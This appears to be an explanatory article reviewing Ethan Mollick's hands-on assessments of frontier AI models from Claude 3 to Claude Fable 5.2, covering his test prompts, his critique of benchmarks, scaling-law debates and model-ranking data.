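# Ethan Mollick's assessments of frontier AI models from Claude 3 to Gemini 3, 2024 to 2025

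## How Ethan Mollick tests and judges new AI models

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and a prominent reviewer of new artificial intelligence (AI) models. He earned his doctorate at MIT, co-founded a startup before entering academia, and became known as a scholar for his research on entrepreneurship. According to his Wharton profile, *Ethan Mollick*, he now co-directs the school's Generative AI Labs and advises numerous organizations. He publishes his reviews in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he says he writes every post himself and asks an AI for comments only after completing a draft. He has written two bestselling books on AI, *Co-Intelligence* (April 2024) and *Co-Existence* (October 2026). Fortune (2025) called him one of the most widely read experts on using AI for business tasks,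 and WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025) said he had advised the White House and Fortune 500 companies.

Mollick's reviews use several recurring terms. A model is the trained program that produces the answers, a prompt is the request a user types, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Mollick sorts models into generations. A GPT-4 class model is roughly as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A Gen3 model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, about ten times as many as GPT-4. A reasoner works through a problem at length before answering. An agent uses tools over many steps to reach a goal, and its harness is the software that gives the model those tools and a place to act. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone may download and run it. A benchmark is a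 fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### The jagged frontier

Mollick calls the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do the jagged frontier, and it doesn't match what people find easy or hard. In *Co-Existence*, Mollick (2026) gives the example of AI that can win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad but can't reliably count the objects in a picture.

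The term comes from a 2023 experiment, and Mollick shares credit for it with his co-authors in Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts that the researchers randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. On product-innovation work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced results that graders rated about 32% higher. They did worse on a brand strategy case that required reconciling a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes, because GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clues. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the overview.

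The researchers had chosen the case because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are. But experienced professionals, doing something close to their daily work, often failed to notice that the task was beyond the model. Mollick later reused the word "jagged" in "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), his label for AI that is superhuman in many areas but unreliable enough to need human expertise.

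### What he does with a new model

If the frontier of AI ability is jagged, a single score can't describe a model, and someone has to find out which tasks it can and can't do. Mollick does this by hand, often before the model is released to the public. He had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

His prompts are short and leave much open. In *Sign of the future*, his One Useful Thing review of GPT-5.5, he asked for a 3D simulation of a harbor town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD that "should look beautiful" and give the user some control. He gave the same prompt to models ranging from OpenAI's year-old o3 to the best open-weight model at the time, and posted every result in a public gallery. Only GPT-5.5 Pro modeled a town that evolved, while the others just replaced buildings as time passed. GPT-5.5 Pro took 20 minutes, compared with 33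 for its predecessor.

His feedback can be just as loose. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 5.5 a set of charts, picking some of the options it produced and answering others with "make it better". Whether or not he intends it, such vague feedback adds almost none of the reviewer's skill to the result, whereas a detailed correction would add more. He is sometimes more specific. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) recounts asking for a fun website that recreates a notoriously hard poetry course W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and he told the model it had made "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The second was a children's game with bells to ring, and he had to step in again.

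Mollick's most informative tests come from his own field, where he can tell good work from work that is only plausible. He gave GPT-5.5 hundreds of old data files on crowdfunding and asked it to find a hypothesis, test it and write an academic paper, which took four prompts. The literature review and statistics were real, and though the hypothesis was not that interesting, he would have been very happy with the paper as a second-year PhD project. He asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and proposed a service that tells equipment sales representatives about public projects before bidding opens. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed by this plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment at the demo stage, so he could judge the plan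 but not whether the model could have run the company.

### The otter on the plane

Mollick's best-known test, the prompt "otter on a plane using wifi", began as a joke. In *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, published on One Useful Thing in June 2025, he recalls playing with an image generator on a flight with his teenage daughter about two years earlier. The wifi wasn't working and otters were her favorite animal, so he typed the prompt. The results went viral, and he kept using it.

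The otter prompt is a decent test because the picture has to combine an animal, a setting and an action that no otter performs, and because mistakes are easy to see. Versions of the image generator Midjourney from early 2022 produced something like melted fur. By the end of that year the otter was visible but had too many fingers. In 2023 the otter was photorealistic but the keyboard was still wrong, and by 2025 the whole image could pass for a photograph. Mollick also ran a near-identical prompt through video generators and had language models draw the otter in TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams that is so ill-suited to pictures that models have few examples to copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the otter sitting on the wing, a literal reading of "on a plane". Later in 2025 Mollick used an otter drawing to probe how GPT-5 selects a model for a request.

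Mollick shows the best of the first four images, which makes the generators look somewhat better than they are. He states this rule and applies it to every generator, so the trend is more reliable than the quality of any one image.

By November 2025 the plain prompt had become too easy, and Mollick was asking a video model for 1960s documentary footage of a band's last concert before an "incident with the swarm of otters". In April 2026 he asked for an art gallery showing the otter in the styles of Klimt, Rothko, Matisse and others, with readable labels. On October 20, 2026 he said that the Otter Test "has fallen".

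Not everyone gets Mollick's results. The newsletter Thinking Aides tried an elaborate otter prompt from the time of Gemini 3 in *What's Wrong with This Picture?*, asking for otter scientists at a whiteboard and a wall of otter photographs. Few of the images did what the prompt asked, though such errors can be easy to miss in an attractive picture unless each item is checked. A reader who commented on the GPT-5.5 review objected that the test measures what a system can produce and misses the gap between producing something and understanding it. That criticism seems right, and it applies to most of Mollick's showpieces. It applies less to the crowdfunding paper, because there he judged the reasoning as well as the appearance.

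### Ten hours and an impossibility list

Mollick wants other people to test models for themselves. In March 2024, the programmer Simon Willison quoted him on his weblog about "the required 10 hours" a person must spend with a GPT-4 class model to understand how it behaves. Mollick estimated that fewer than 5% of the people in the groups he spoke to had done so. In July 2024, he said people and organizations should keep an "impossibility list" of things AI definitely can't do today but almost can, and retest them whenever a model changes. His example was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery, which no AI could do at the time.

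The list is probably the soundest part of the method, because the user writes down the failures before the new model exists, which makes it harder to pick a flattering example afterwards. However, the user has to keep adding new failures to it.

### Why he distrusts benchmarks

In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing in November 2025, Mollick objects to relying on standard tests. Many questions and answer keys are public, so they end up in training data, by accident or because a developer wants a high score. Even without this problem, a score can be hard to interpret. The popular benchmark MMLU-Pro includes questions on the cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and the title of a 1979 live album by the rock band Cheap Trick, and Mollick has "no idea" what a right answer shows. No one knows, either, whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going from 40% to 41%.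 Some tests contain so many errors that the top score may be impossible to achieve. The few robust ones cover math, science, reasoning and coding, so they are of little use to a buyer who cares about writing or business advice.

Mollick thinks that benchmarks, taken together, track some underlying ability, and he relies on them when he argues that AI keeps improving. But he objects to using a single score to choose a model for a particular job.

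His research group had already shown that a single score can be unreliable. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with PhDs in the subject score 65%. Many evaluations ask each question once, but the group asked each one 100 times in each of four wordings, which produced 19,800 answers per wording for each model. The standard wording told the model how to format its answer, and another version dropped that instruction. The other two opened with "Please answer" and "I order you to answer".

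GPT-4o's margin over random guessing depended heavily on the pass mark, even though the answers being scored were the same. If a question counted as passed only when the model got it right all 100 times, GPT-4o beat random guessing by 5 percentage points under the standard wording, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The margin was 11 points when the pass mark was 90 correct answers out of 100, and 22 points when it was a bare majority.

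Politeness had large effects on individual questions, but they mostly canceled out. The share of correct answers differed by 61 points between "please" and "I order" on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The group chose these questions after seeing the results and didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but gaps that wide over 100 runs per wording aren't due to chance. Across all 198 questions, the two wordings performed about equally, except that "please" gave GPT-4o-mini a 6.6-point edge under the majority rule. Dropping the format instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1 under the strictest pass mark. It made no significant difference under the majority rule, so the report's conclusion that formatting is "consistently important" holds only for users who need near-perfect reliability.

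Both models were middling even in March 2025, and the results are now dated. The newsletter Every reports scores of 96% for Astra and 93% for Fable 5 on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the results of a model that is right that often can vary far less. One answer to one prompt is still weak evidence, which is a problem for Mollick's reviews as well as for benchmarks.

### The job interview, and how his own reviews compare

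Mollick advises organizations to choose an AI model much as they would hire a person, by running each model several times on real tasks from their own work and having experts assess the results. His template is GDPval, an OpenAI study in which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote projects that take an expert four to seven hours. AI models and a second group of paid experts did the projects, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI.

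He also tests judgment, because models differ in temperament too. He asked several models to rate the viability of GuacaDrone, a company that delivers guacamole by drone, on a scale of 1 to 10, and repeated the question ten times with each. He would have given it a 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they varied widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. A company that takes advice at scale from a model that scores every idea three or four points too high will end up pursuing some bad ideas.

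By that standard, his own reviews fall short. He typically shows one run per prompt and chooses which results to feature. He is also the only judge and, unlike the GDPval graders, knows which model he is judging. He concedes much of this, calling tests based on "vibes" very idiosyncratic and any competition between models unfair without more rigor. Still, his reviews pick up flaws that benchmarks miss because noticing them takes a specialist or at least an interested reader, such as a dull hypothesis in a sound paper or an accurate website that is no fun.

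Early access also creates problems for reviewers. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* criticized a YouTuber named Theo, whom OpenAI had invited to test the model before launch and who loved a version that differed from the one the public got. The post argued that nobody should make very confident statements about a model in the first few days, and that taking part in a launch makes a reviewer's impressions more favorable even when the reviewer sincerely believes otherwise. The post wasn't about Mollick, but its warning about haste also applies to him, since he wrote the GPT-5.5 review before he knew all the details of the launch.

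He is in a stronger position on money. He ended that review by saying that he takes no money from OpenAI or any other AI laboratory and that OpenAI had not seen the post in advance. In Topol and Mollick's *Ethan Mollick on AI* (2026), the physician Eric Topol also describes him as independent and not funded by AI companies. The GPT-5.5 disclosure doesn't cover the terms of access, such as any non-disclosure agreement, and early access is a favor that a laboratory can withdraw.

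## Claude 3 and GPT-4o: rivals catch up with GPT-4

For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, no other company had a model as capable. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. No model since has led it for 100 days.

Mollick came to a similar view by using the models. In February 2024, he published "tasting notes" on Gemini Advanced, the paid version of Google's chatbot. In March, in One Useful Thing's *Which AI should I use?*, he counted it among three GPT-4 class models, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 itself and Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's new family. He thought Google and Anthropic had caught up with GPT-4, which was by then a year old, but that neither had definitively beaten it.

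Gemini, Claude and GPT-4 each cost $20 a month, and Mollick thought they had different strengths. He called Gemini an excellent explainer, though it didn't accept uploaded files. Claude was the best writer and seemed capable of surprising insight. GPT-4 was "pleasantly neutral" and had the most features, including Code Interpreter, which runs the code the model writes, and GPTs, which are customized chatbots that users can build and share. Published tests differed on which model was best, and Mollick told readers to pick a favorite.

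### The most haunted model

Mollick described all three models as "full of ghosts" and Claude 3 as perhaps "the most haunted". He meant that they gave him the weird illusion of talking to a sentient being, though he stated that they aren't. He was starting to think the illusion came with size, because a large enough language model emulates a human very well.

If Mollick was right, ghostliness would be a rough sign that a rival had caught up with GPT-4, but tuning could also explain both of his examples. He mentioned a debate over whether Claude seemed human because of something in the model or because Anthropic had designed it to. His other example, Pi, was a chatbot tuned for conversation that ran on a model slightly below GPT-4 class. Ghostliness is therefore better evidence of what a model is like to talk to than of how capable it is.

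### An atomic lawnmower in *The Great Gatsby*

Mollick expected the next big differences between models to come partly from the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-4's window in ChatGPT held roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, too few for most novels. The usual workaround was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a set of documents for passages that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. Mollick had reason to distrust RAG, because a GPT-4 system using it had invented a point when summarizing one of his papers, and the point was so plausible that only someone who had written the paper would have noticed. Google's Gemini 1.5, then in private beta, could accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for several books.

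To compare the two approaches, he doctored a copy of *The Great Gatsby* so that Daisy plays a game called "iphone-in-a-box" and a gardener casually uses an atomic lawnmower. He gave the text to a GPT-4 chatbot that could search it through RAG, uploaded the whole book to Gemini 1.5, and asked both whether there was anything weird about it. The GPT-4 chatbot failed because the question was too vague to suggest an obvious search term. Gemini found the changes, as well as a jarring passage that really is in the novel.

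The test demonstrates well that some questions require reading the whole text. It can't show that Gemini was the smarter model, because GPT-4 received only the passages the search returned. Claude 3 would have been a fairer comparison, since its context window held more than 150,000 words, but Mollick left it out. He also planted anachronisms, which are easier to spot than a contradiction between two chapters.

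### Swapping one model for another

Mollick was surprised that the three models responded to prompts so similarly, since he saw no reason why they should. He inferred that a user could replace one GPT-4 class model with another and get fairly similar results. People were therefore not "locked in" to one company, which gave the labs another reason to rush out better models.

The speed at which users moved to new models is weak evidence that they switch companies. Axios' *AI models' supersonic progress, in 120 slides* (2025) reported that new models typically spent three weeks at the top of the usage charts before newer ones displaced them. However, some of that turnover could come from users moving from one OpenAI model to the next.

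The inference also has two gaps. Models that accept the same prompts don't always give the same answers, as Mollick found in 2025 when he asked several of them to rate his guacamole-drone company. Users would also have to move more than their prompts. Someone who had built GPTs in ChatGPT couldn't take them to Claude, and Mollick himself listed GPTs among GPT-4's main advantages.

Mollick acknowledged that three models stuck at about the same level "may represent a plateau in AI abilities", but he expected models like GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 to change that in the coming months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead on Epoch's index in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1-mini took it in September, but GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025.

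### GPT-4o and free access

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. In his One Useful Thing review that day, Mollick called it the smartest model he had used but not a major leap over GPT-4. He considered GPT-4 a tenfold improvement over GPT-3.5, which free ChatGPT users had been using. He wrote that OpenAI had cemented its lead again, at least for the night.

He thought the biggest effect would come from the business decision to give GPT-4o to everyone, including people who didn't pay. When he asked audiences who used ChatGPT, almost every hand went up, but at most 5% stayed up when he asked who had used GPT-4. In his view, most people were judging AI by a model comparable to a high school sophomore when they could have been working with one comparable to a PhD student. A show of hands is a crude measure, but people who attend talks on AI are probably more interested in it than most, so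 the share of the general public who had used GPT-4 may well have been lower.

Mollick expected free access to GPT-4o to change schools and workplaces. Students who couldn't afford GPT-4 would get a powerful tutor, and cheating would become ubiquitous. Employees could build GPTs without waiting for their company to buy access. At the drugmaker Moderna, which had already bought access, a quarter of active users had built a GPT. He also cited a finding that GPT-4's advice raised the profits of high-performing small businesses in Kenya by 15%, though this doesn't show that free access would help everyone.

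Mollick assessed GPT-4o only as a text model. He hadn't yet tried its most heavily promoted features and had seen only demonstrations of them, so he reserved judgment. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single model handles text, sound and images. OpenAI's demonstrations showed it holding a spoken conversation with almost no delay, coping with interruptions, reacting to images from a camera and creating images with precise control.

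Free access spread AI widely, but it closed the gap between paying and non-paying users only briefly. In late 2025, One Useful Thing put weekly AI use at about 10% of humanity, the vast majority on free tools. By then the best models were mostly behind a paywall again. In June 2025 Mollick called the free versions "demos, not tools", and in February 2026 he blamed free models for many of the stupid AI answers people posted online.

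### A smaller Claude overtakes a larger one

OpenAI's renewed lead ended on June 20, 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed at the top of Epoch's index for 84 days. In a One Useful Thing guide from January 2025, Mollick wrote that the mid-size Claude 3.5 Sonnet "consistently outperforms its larger sibling Claude 3 Opus". He found it "very, very good" and often clever and insightful in ways that other models weren't. It had fewer features than ChatGPT or Gemini and couldn't search the web.

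According to the same guide, bigger models get disproportionately smarter. That may be true of models built the same way at about the same time, but a newer, smaller model had beaten a larger one within four months. A company could therefore catch up without building the largest model.

In that guide, Mollick named Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as good choices for most people. He also recommended looking at DeepSeek r1, a free open-weight reasoning model that was the first model from outside the United States to come near the top of the rankings. He still considered OpenAI's o1 family the most capable reasoning models.

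### Models converge, then diverge

In *Using AI Right Now*, published in One Useful Thing in June 2025, Mollick again recommended Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT and told readers they couldn't go wrong with any of them. He doubted that DeepSeek would keep up in the long term. He also wrote that the best overall system now mattered more than the best model.

Mollick was more emphatic in his February 2026 One Useful Thing guide, calling the top models "remarkably close in overall capability". He thought the app and harness now mattered more than the model for most people, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had clear leads over Google in these areas. When he gave the three chatbots similar requests, ChatGPT and Claude returned working spreadsheets and PowerPoint files with citations he could follow, while Gemini couldn't produce either kind of file and gave no citations. He judged Gemini's underlying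 model just as good and expected Google to catch up soon.

Scores on Epoch AI's index support Mollick's view that the leading models were close together in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6, GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4, differences well within the margin of error. The products built on the models were further apart, but that gap wasn't entirely new. In March 2024, Gemini lacked file uploads, while GPT-4 could already run code.

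The models didn't stay close. On June 9, 2026, Mollick (2026) reported in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that Anthropic's new Claude Fable beat nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". The index shows no such margin over OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3 to Fable 5's 161.0. Mollick had set Fable tasks that kept it working for up to a dozen hours, and he may have seen a difference that the benchmarks didn't capture. But Google had clearly fallen behind, with its Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, at 155.1, about six points below both. OpenAI had needed seven months, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to gain that much.

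Mollick's July 2026 guide in One Useful Thing recommended only ChatGPT and Claude for serious work. Willison (2026) attributed Gemini's removal from the list to Google's lack of an established agent product. Mollick did write that Google had nothing close to Codex and Claude Code, the agent products of OpenAI and Anthropic, but he also wrote that it had "no leading frontier model". The idea that gaps between models closed while gaps between products opened fits February 2026 well, but by July Google was behind in both.

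Agents also weaken his 2024 argument about lock-in. In July he asked ChatGPT and Claude to prepare a seminar and answer any outstanding messages about it. Claude drafted an email to a colleague, but ChatGPT sent one, because he had given it permission to send email for him. A prompt may still work in either product, but what it does now depends on permissions and connections that a user has to set up again after switching.

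Chinese laboratories remained further behind. In June 2026, in One Useful Thing, Mollick put their open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and warned that they didn't always perform as well as their benchmarks suggested. On the index, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first American model to score that high. If Mollick is right that benchmarks overstate these models' performance, the real lag is longer.

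Google may catch up. In his November 2026 review of Fable 5.2, Mollick called competing models from OpenAI and Google "inevitable" and expected them soon.

### Twenty leaders and 180 models

In October 2026, Mollick counted 20 models that had held the lead at some point since GPT-4, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. He also counted 180 models that were better than GPT-4 was at its release.

Epoch's index is the most likely source for the count of leaders. By June 2026 it had recorded 17 leaders after GPT-4. They stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and at that pace two or three more would have followed by October. The figure of 180 fits the index less well, because the index covered only 168 models in total in June. Either it grew substantially over the summer or the figure came from somewhere else.

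Counting changes of leader makes the race look more open than it was. Epoch AI counts a change whenever the estimated score rises, even if the difference is within the margin of error or both models come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on September 12, 2024 and lost it to OpenAI's own o1 in December, so the company led for 194 days in a row. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for the record. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both are probably true, and the second doesn't require any new competitors. The three companies Mollick named in March 2024 are the only ones in his count of leaders two and a half years later.

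The 180 models are stronger evidence that rivals have caught up, because that evidence doesn't depend on small differences among the top models. Many are open-weight, and nineteen can run on a modern smartphone. For a year, only one company had a model as capable as GPT-4, but that level of ability is now widely available.

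## Claude 3.7, o3 and Gemini 2.5: the case for steady gains

In March 2024 Mollick conceded that progress might have plateaued, since three models were stuck near GPT-4's level. But a month later he opened *What just happened, what is happening next* by saying that the best current estimates showed the capabilities of large language models doubling every 5 to 14 months.

### What the 5 to 14 months measured

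Mollick took the range from a study led by Epoch AI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, asked how much computing power, or compute, it takes to train a model to a fixed standard, and how fast that amount had fallen. They gathered the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, where the test is how well a model predicts the next word. They then fitted a formula of this form:

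L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To capture better training methods, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year. From the rate that best fitted the data, they calculated that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference gave a wider range of 2 to 22 months, at 90% confidence.

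So the study measured the decline in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and Mollick reported it as rising performance. This is an easy mistake to make. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a plain-language summary of the paper, describes a pace "equivalent to doubling computational power every 5 to 14 months". But a model trained with twice the compute isn't twice as capable, and there is no agreed unit for measuring capability that way.

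The paper does support a weaker claim, that the inputs to AI were growing even faster than Mollick suggested. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that developers were also doubling their physical compute about every six months. Together, the two trends imply that effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware, doubled every three and a half months. How much these inputs improved AI's abilities is a separate question. The study also provides little evidence about the models Mollick went on to review, because its data stopped in 2023 and covered only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from text.

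Progress in methods may also have been less smooth than a single halving time implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 72% of the efficiency gains measured at 2023 scale, in logarithmic terms, to one change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. Ho and colleagues had put the transformer's share at about 20%.

### The diminishing-returns objection

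Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, caught the error within days. He correctly wrote in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that the study "says literally nothing about capabilities improving".

Marcus then argued that progress had slowed. He plotted scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, which jumped hugely from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but rose very little from GPT-4 to the newly updated GPT-4 Turbo. He acknowledged that a score near 100% has little room to rise, so he added the *New York Times* puzzle Connections, where models scored far below the maximum. Those scores also rose sharply with GPT-4 and modestly afterwards. He noted that five to seven recent models had matched GPT-4, but none was decisively ahead.

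The Connections chart is the better evidence, but 13 months was a short time to find a plateau. Almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo was an update to an existing model. Marcus repeated the claim in November 2024 in *CONFIRMED*, this time citing the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that more chips were no longer bringing more intelligence, and a report that improvements were slowing in OpenAI's coming Orion model.

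The performance of later models contradicted part of Marcus's argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoners, so Marcus may have been right that simply training larger models was producing smaller gains, but wrong that developers had no other way to improve them.

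### Two scaling laws

Mollick based his February 2025 review of Claude 3.7 and Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the idea that developers could improve models in two ways. He presented two graphs from OpenAI that plot scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition, against compute. One shows that scores rise with the compute used in training. The other shows that they also rise when a finished model uses more compute on each problem before answering, which is how a reasoner works.

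Mollick's rule of thumb for training was that ten times the compute produces a linear gain. The score is roughly a + b × log10(C), where C is training compute and a and b are constants. If going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations adds ten points, going from 10^25 to 10^26 adds ten more, at ten times the cost. Steady gains therefore require exponential growth in compute, and each additional dollar adds less than the last. On this view, Marcus's "diminishing returns" and Mollick's steady improvement can both be true as long as companies keep multiplying their spending. If compute doubles every six months, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

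Letting a model think longer requires no new training run, but it adds a compute cost to every question. Mollick expected the new generation to use both methods.

Mollick mostly tested Claude himself. He gave it a proposal for an educational AI tool and asked for an interactive 3D display of the system's design. Claude produced one with no errors and added a step-by-step demonstration that he hadn't requested. From two short prompts, it made a time-travel game with crude pixel graphics, drawn entirely in code. He also gave it a 24-page academic paper about teaching games and instruction manuals for unrelated games, then asked for a customer's guide to the game in the paper. He called the result a week of PhD-level work done in seconds. That seems generous, since writing a game manual isn't typical PhD work, but the task did require Claude to take ideas from one kind of document and the form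 from another.

Mollick thought Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 were similar on benchmarks, but found Claude 3.7 more clever for his purposes. Grok 3 was free and had more features, including a good research tool, but he thought amateurs would find it harder to use for coding.

### A Gen3 class of one

Mollick's review originally treated both models as Gen3, the class above 10^26 training operations. Anthropic then told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Mollick added a note, relabeled Claude an advanced model, and said this was the only significant change.

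It weakened the argument about scale even more. Grok 3 was now the only confirmed Gen3 model, and Mollick's evidence that the training law still held was that it had the highest benchmark scores of any base model (a model without added reasoning). One model isn't enough to separate the effect of compute from the effect of other improvements. GPT-4 was 23 months old by then. If methods had kept improving at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the gains over that period would have been equivalent to almost seven times as much compute, not far below the tenfold increase Mollick credited. Claude 3.7 had also roughly matched Grok 3 on a smaller training budget.

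The wider claim that models were still improving held up after the correction. A developer had kept pace without the extra compute, so progress didn't depend on scale alone.

Before OpenAI released o3, Mollick also wrote that it "seems to be a Gen3 model", and in April he called it "presumably" larger than GPT-4. The first guess is about training compute and the second is about size. These can differ because a developer can use more compute on a model of the same size by training it for longer. OpenAI disclosed neither figure at release, so neither guess can serve as a second example to support his argument.

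Mollick had stronger evidence on prices. GPT-4 had cost about $50 per million tokens when it came out, he wrote, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, which he considered more capable than the original GPT-4, cost about 12 cents. The price fell by a factor of about 417 in 23 months, halving about every 2.6 months. This compares a flagship with another company's budget model, which is fair if the budget model really is better. But the price per token can understate the cost of an answer, because a reasoning model may use thousands of tokens on a question that an older model answered in a few hundred.

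In October 2026 Mollick used a better unit, the cost of one correct answer on the science benchmark GPQA, which accounts for both the length of the reasoning and the wrong answers. That cost had dropped from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750.

### The cheese shop and the surgeon

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were released within weeks of each other in the spring of 2025. For *On Jagged AGI*, published that April, Mollick returned to a prompt from his first AI book, in which he had asked GPT-4 for marketing slogans for a cheese shop. He gave o3 what he called an "ever so slightly more involved" version, asking for 20 slogans and a way to choose the best, a financial and marketing plan with a competitor analysis, a logo, and a mock-up website with five to ten cheeses. The model searched the web, wrote code, and finished everything in less than two minutes.

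The new prompt was much more complex, so the comparison shows how much more Mollick could ask for at once. It doesn't show whether o3 wrote better slogans or whether the financial plan was sound. Two smaller tests gave a similar impression. o3 zoomed in on details and ran searches to guess where a photograph had been taken. It also worked out what the data was in an unlabeled spreadsheet about the history of machine learning and wrote a statistical report, though Mollick had to give feedback on the layout.

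Mollick judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be as "smart" as o3 and noted that it was free, but found it less able to act as an agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, put Claude 3.7's time horizon at about 50 minutes and o3's at about 110 minutes. This is a large gain for models released about two months apart, and it fits Mollick's enthusiasm.

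Mollick then gave o3 an altered version of a classic riddle, which it failed. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son"; the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version has no father, and the surgeon says "I can operate on this boy!", so there is nothing to explain. o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick concluded that the original appeared so often in its training data that the model missed the changes, at least initially.

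A reader offered a kinder explanation, that o3 had silently corrected what looked like a garbled riddle, as it does with typing errors. This is plausible, and many people would do the same, but the answer was still wrong. o3 could have asked whether Mollick had meant "can't" instead of answering confidently.

### "Jagged AGI" in 2025 and 2026

The economist Tyler Cowen had just declared that o3 was AGI. Mollick said he didn't know, because people disagree about whether AGI means average or expert human performance, and on how many tasks. He suggested the term "Jagged AGI" instead. He argued that a model that could build a business plan in two minutes but fail a trick question was superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, though they would often need expertise to find out where they could trust it. He added that a good enough Jagged AGI might eventually beat humans even at its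 weakest tasks.

The two men's views differed less than their labels did. Cowen didn't think that reaching AGI would matter much to daily life in the near term, and Mollick agreed that organizations change far more slowly than technology. But Mollick thought agents might speed up that change by navigating human systems on their own. He also allowed that models might stop improving.

The term's weakness is that "enough areas" has no threshold. Mollick himself pointed out that a calculator is superhuman at some things and useless at others. He answered that o3 could do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it had no specific training for. That is a real difference, but one of degree.

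When Mollick used the term AGI again for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, he first defined it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The definition left out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. He said Fable was "almost" there, which is a much stronger claim than the one he made about o3 using the same term.

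Part of Mollick's evidence came from asking Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for doing this. The model studied the keyboard's control software to learn how to change the lights and respond to the knob, and it wrote six games, all on the first try. It also proposed a business to him, for which it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and it estimated its own chance of success at 20% to 40%.

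By then, in Mollick's account, the remaining gaps were in taste and judgment rather than simple errors or hallucinations. He checked Fable's website recreating Auden's poetry course, both himself and with other advanced models, and found no major errors. But Fable made the course first dull and then childish, and it confidently explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself. He admitted that he couldn't always tell whether a weakness came from the AI or from his own vague request. These failures are harder to spot than a wrong answer to the surgeon riddle, which anyone can mark, because the reader has to know what a good poetry course is like.

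### Eight doublings

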